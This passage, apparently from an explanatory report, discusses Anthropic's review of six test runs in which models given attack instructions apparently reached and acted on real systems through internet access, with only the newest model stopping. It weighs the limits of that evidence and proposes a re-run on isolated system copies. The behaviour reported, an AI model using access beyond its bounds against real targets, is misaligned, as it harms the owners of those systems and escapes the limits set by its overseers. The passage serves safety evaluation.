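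Anthropic mentions that newer models may behave better, since only the newest of the three stopped, but warns that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios and different evidence that their targets were real. To work out how often models misuse real access, we would need to know in how many runs a model actually came across a real system. The 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed are those in which a model *could* have obtained internet access, so dividing the six runs by that total wouldn't give the rate.

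All six runs took place in a test whose instructions told the model to attack something, so none of them shows what the models would do outside a test. The models also ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic thinks the models might have acted differently if the prompt had correctly described their internet access. Engineers could investigate this by re-running an exercise from a saved point, changing only the sentence about internet access, and seeing whether the model stops. To do this safely, they would have to use copies of the real systems on an isolated network. The new sentence would then be false, so they would be testing what the model does when it believes it has real access.
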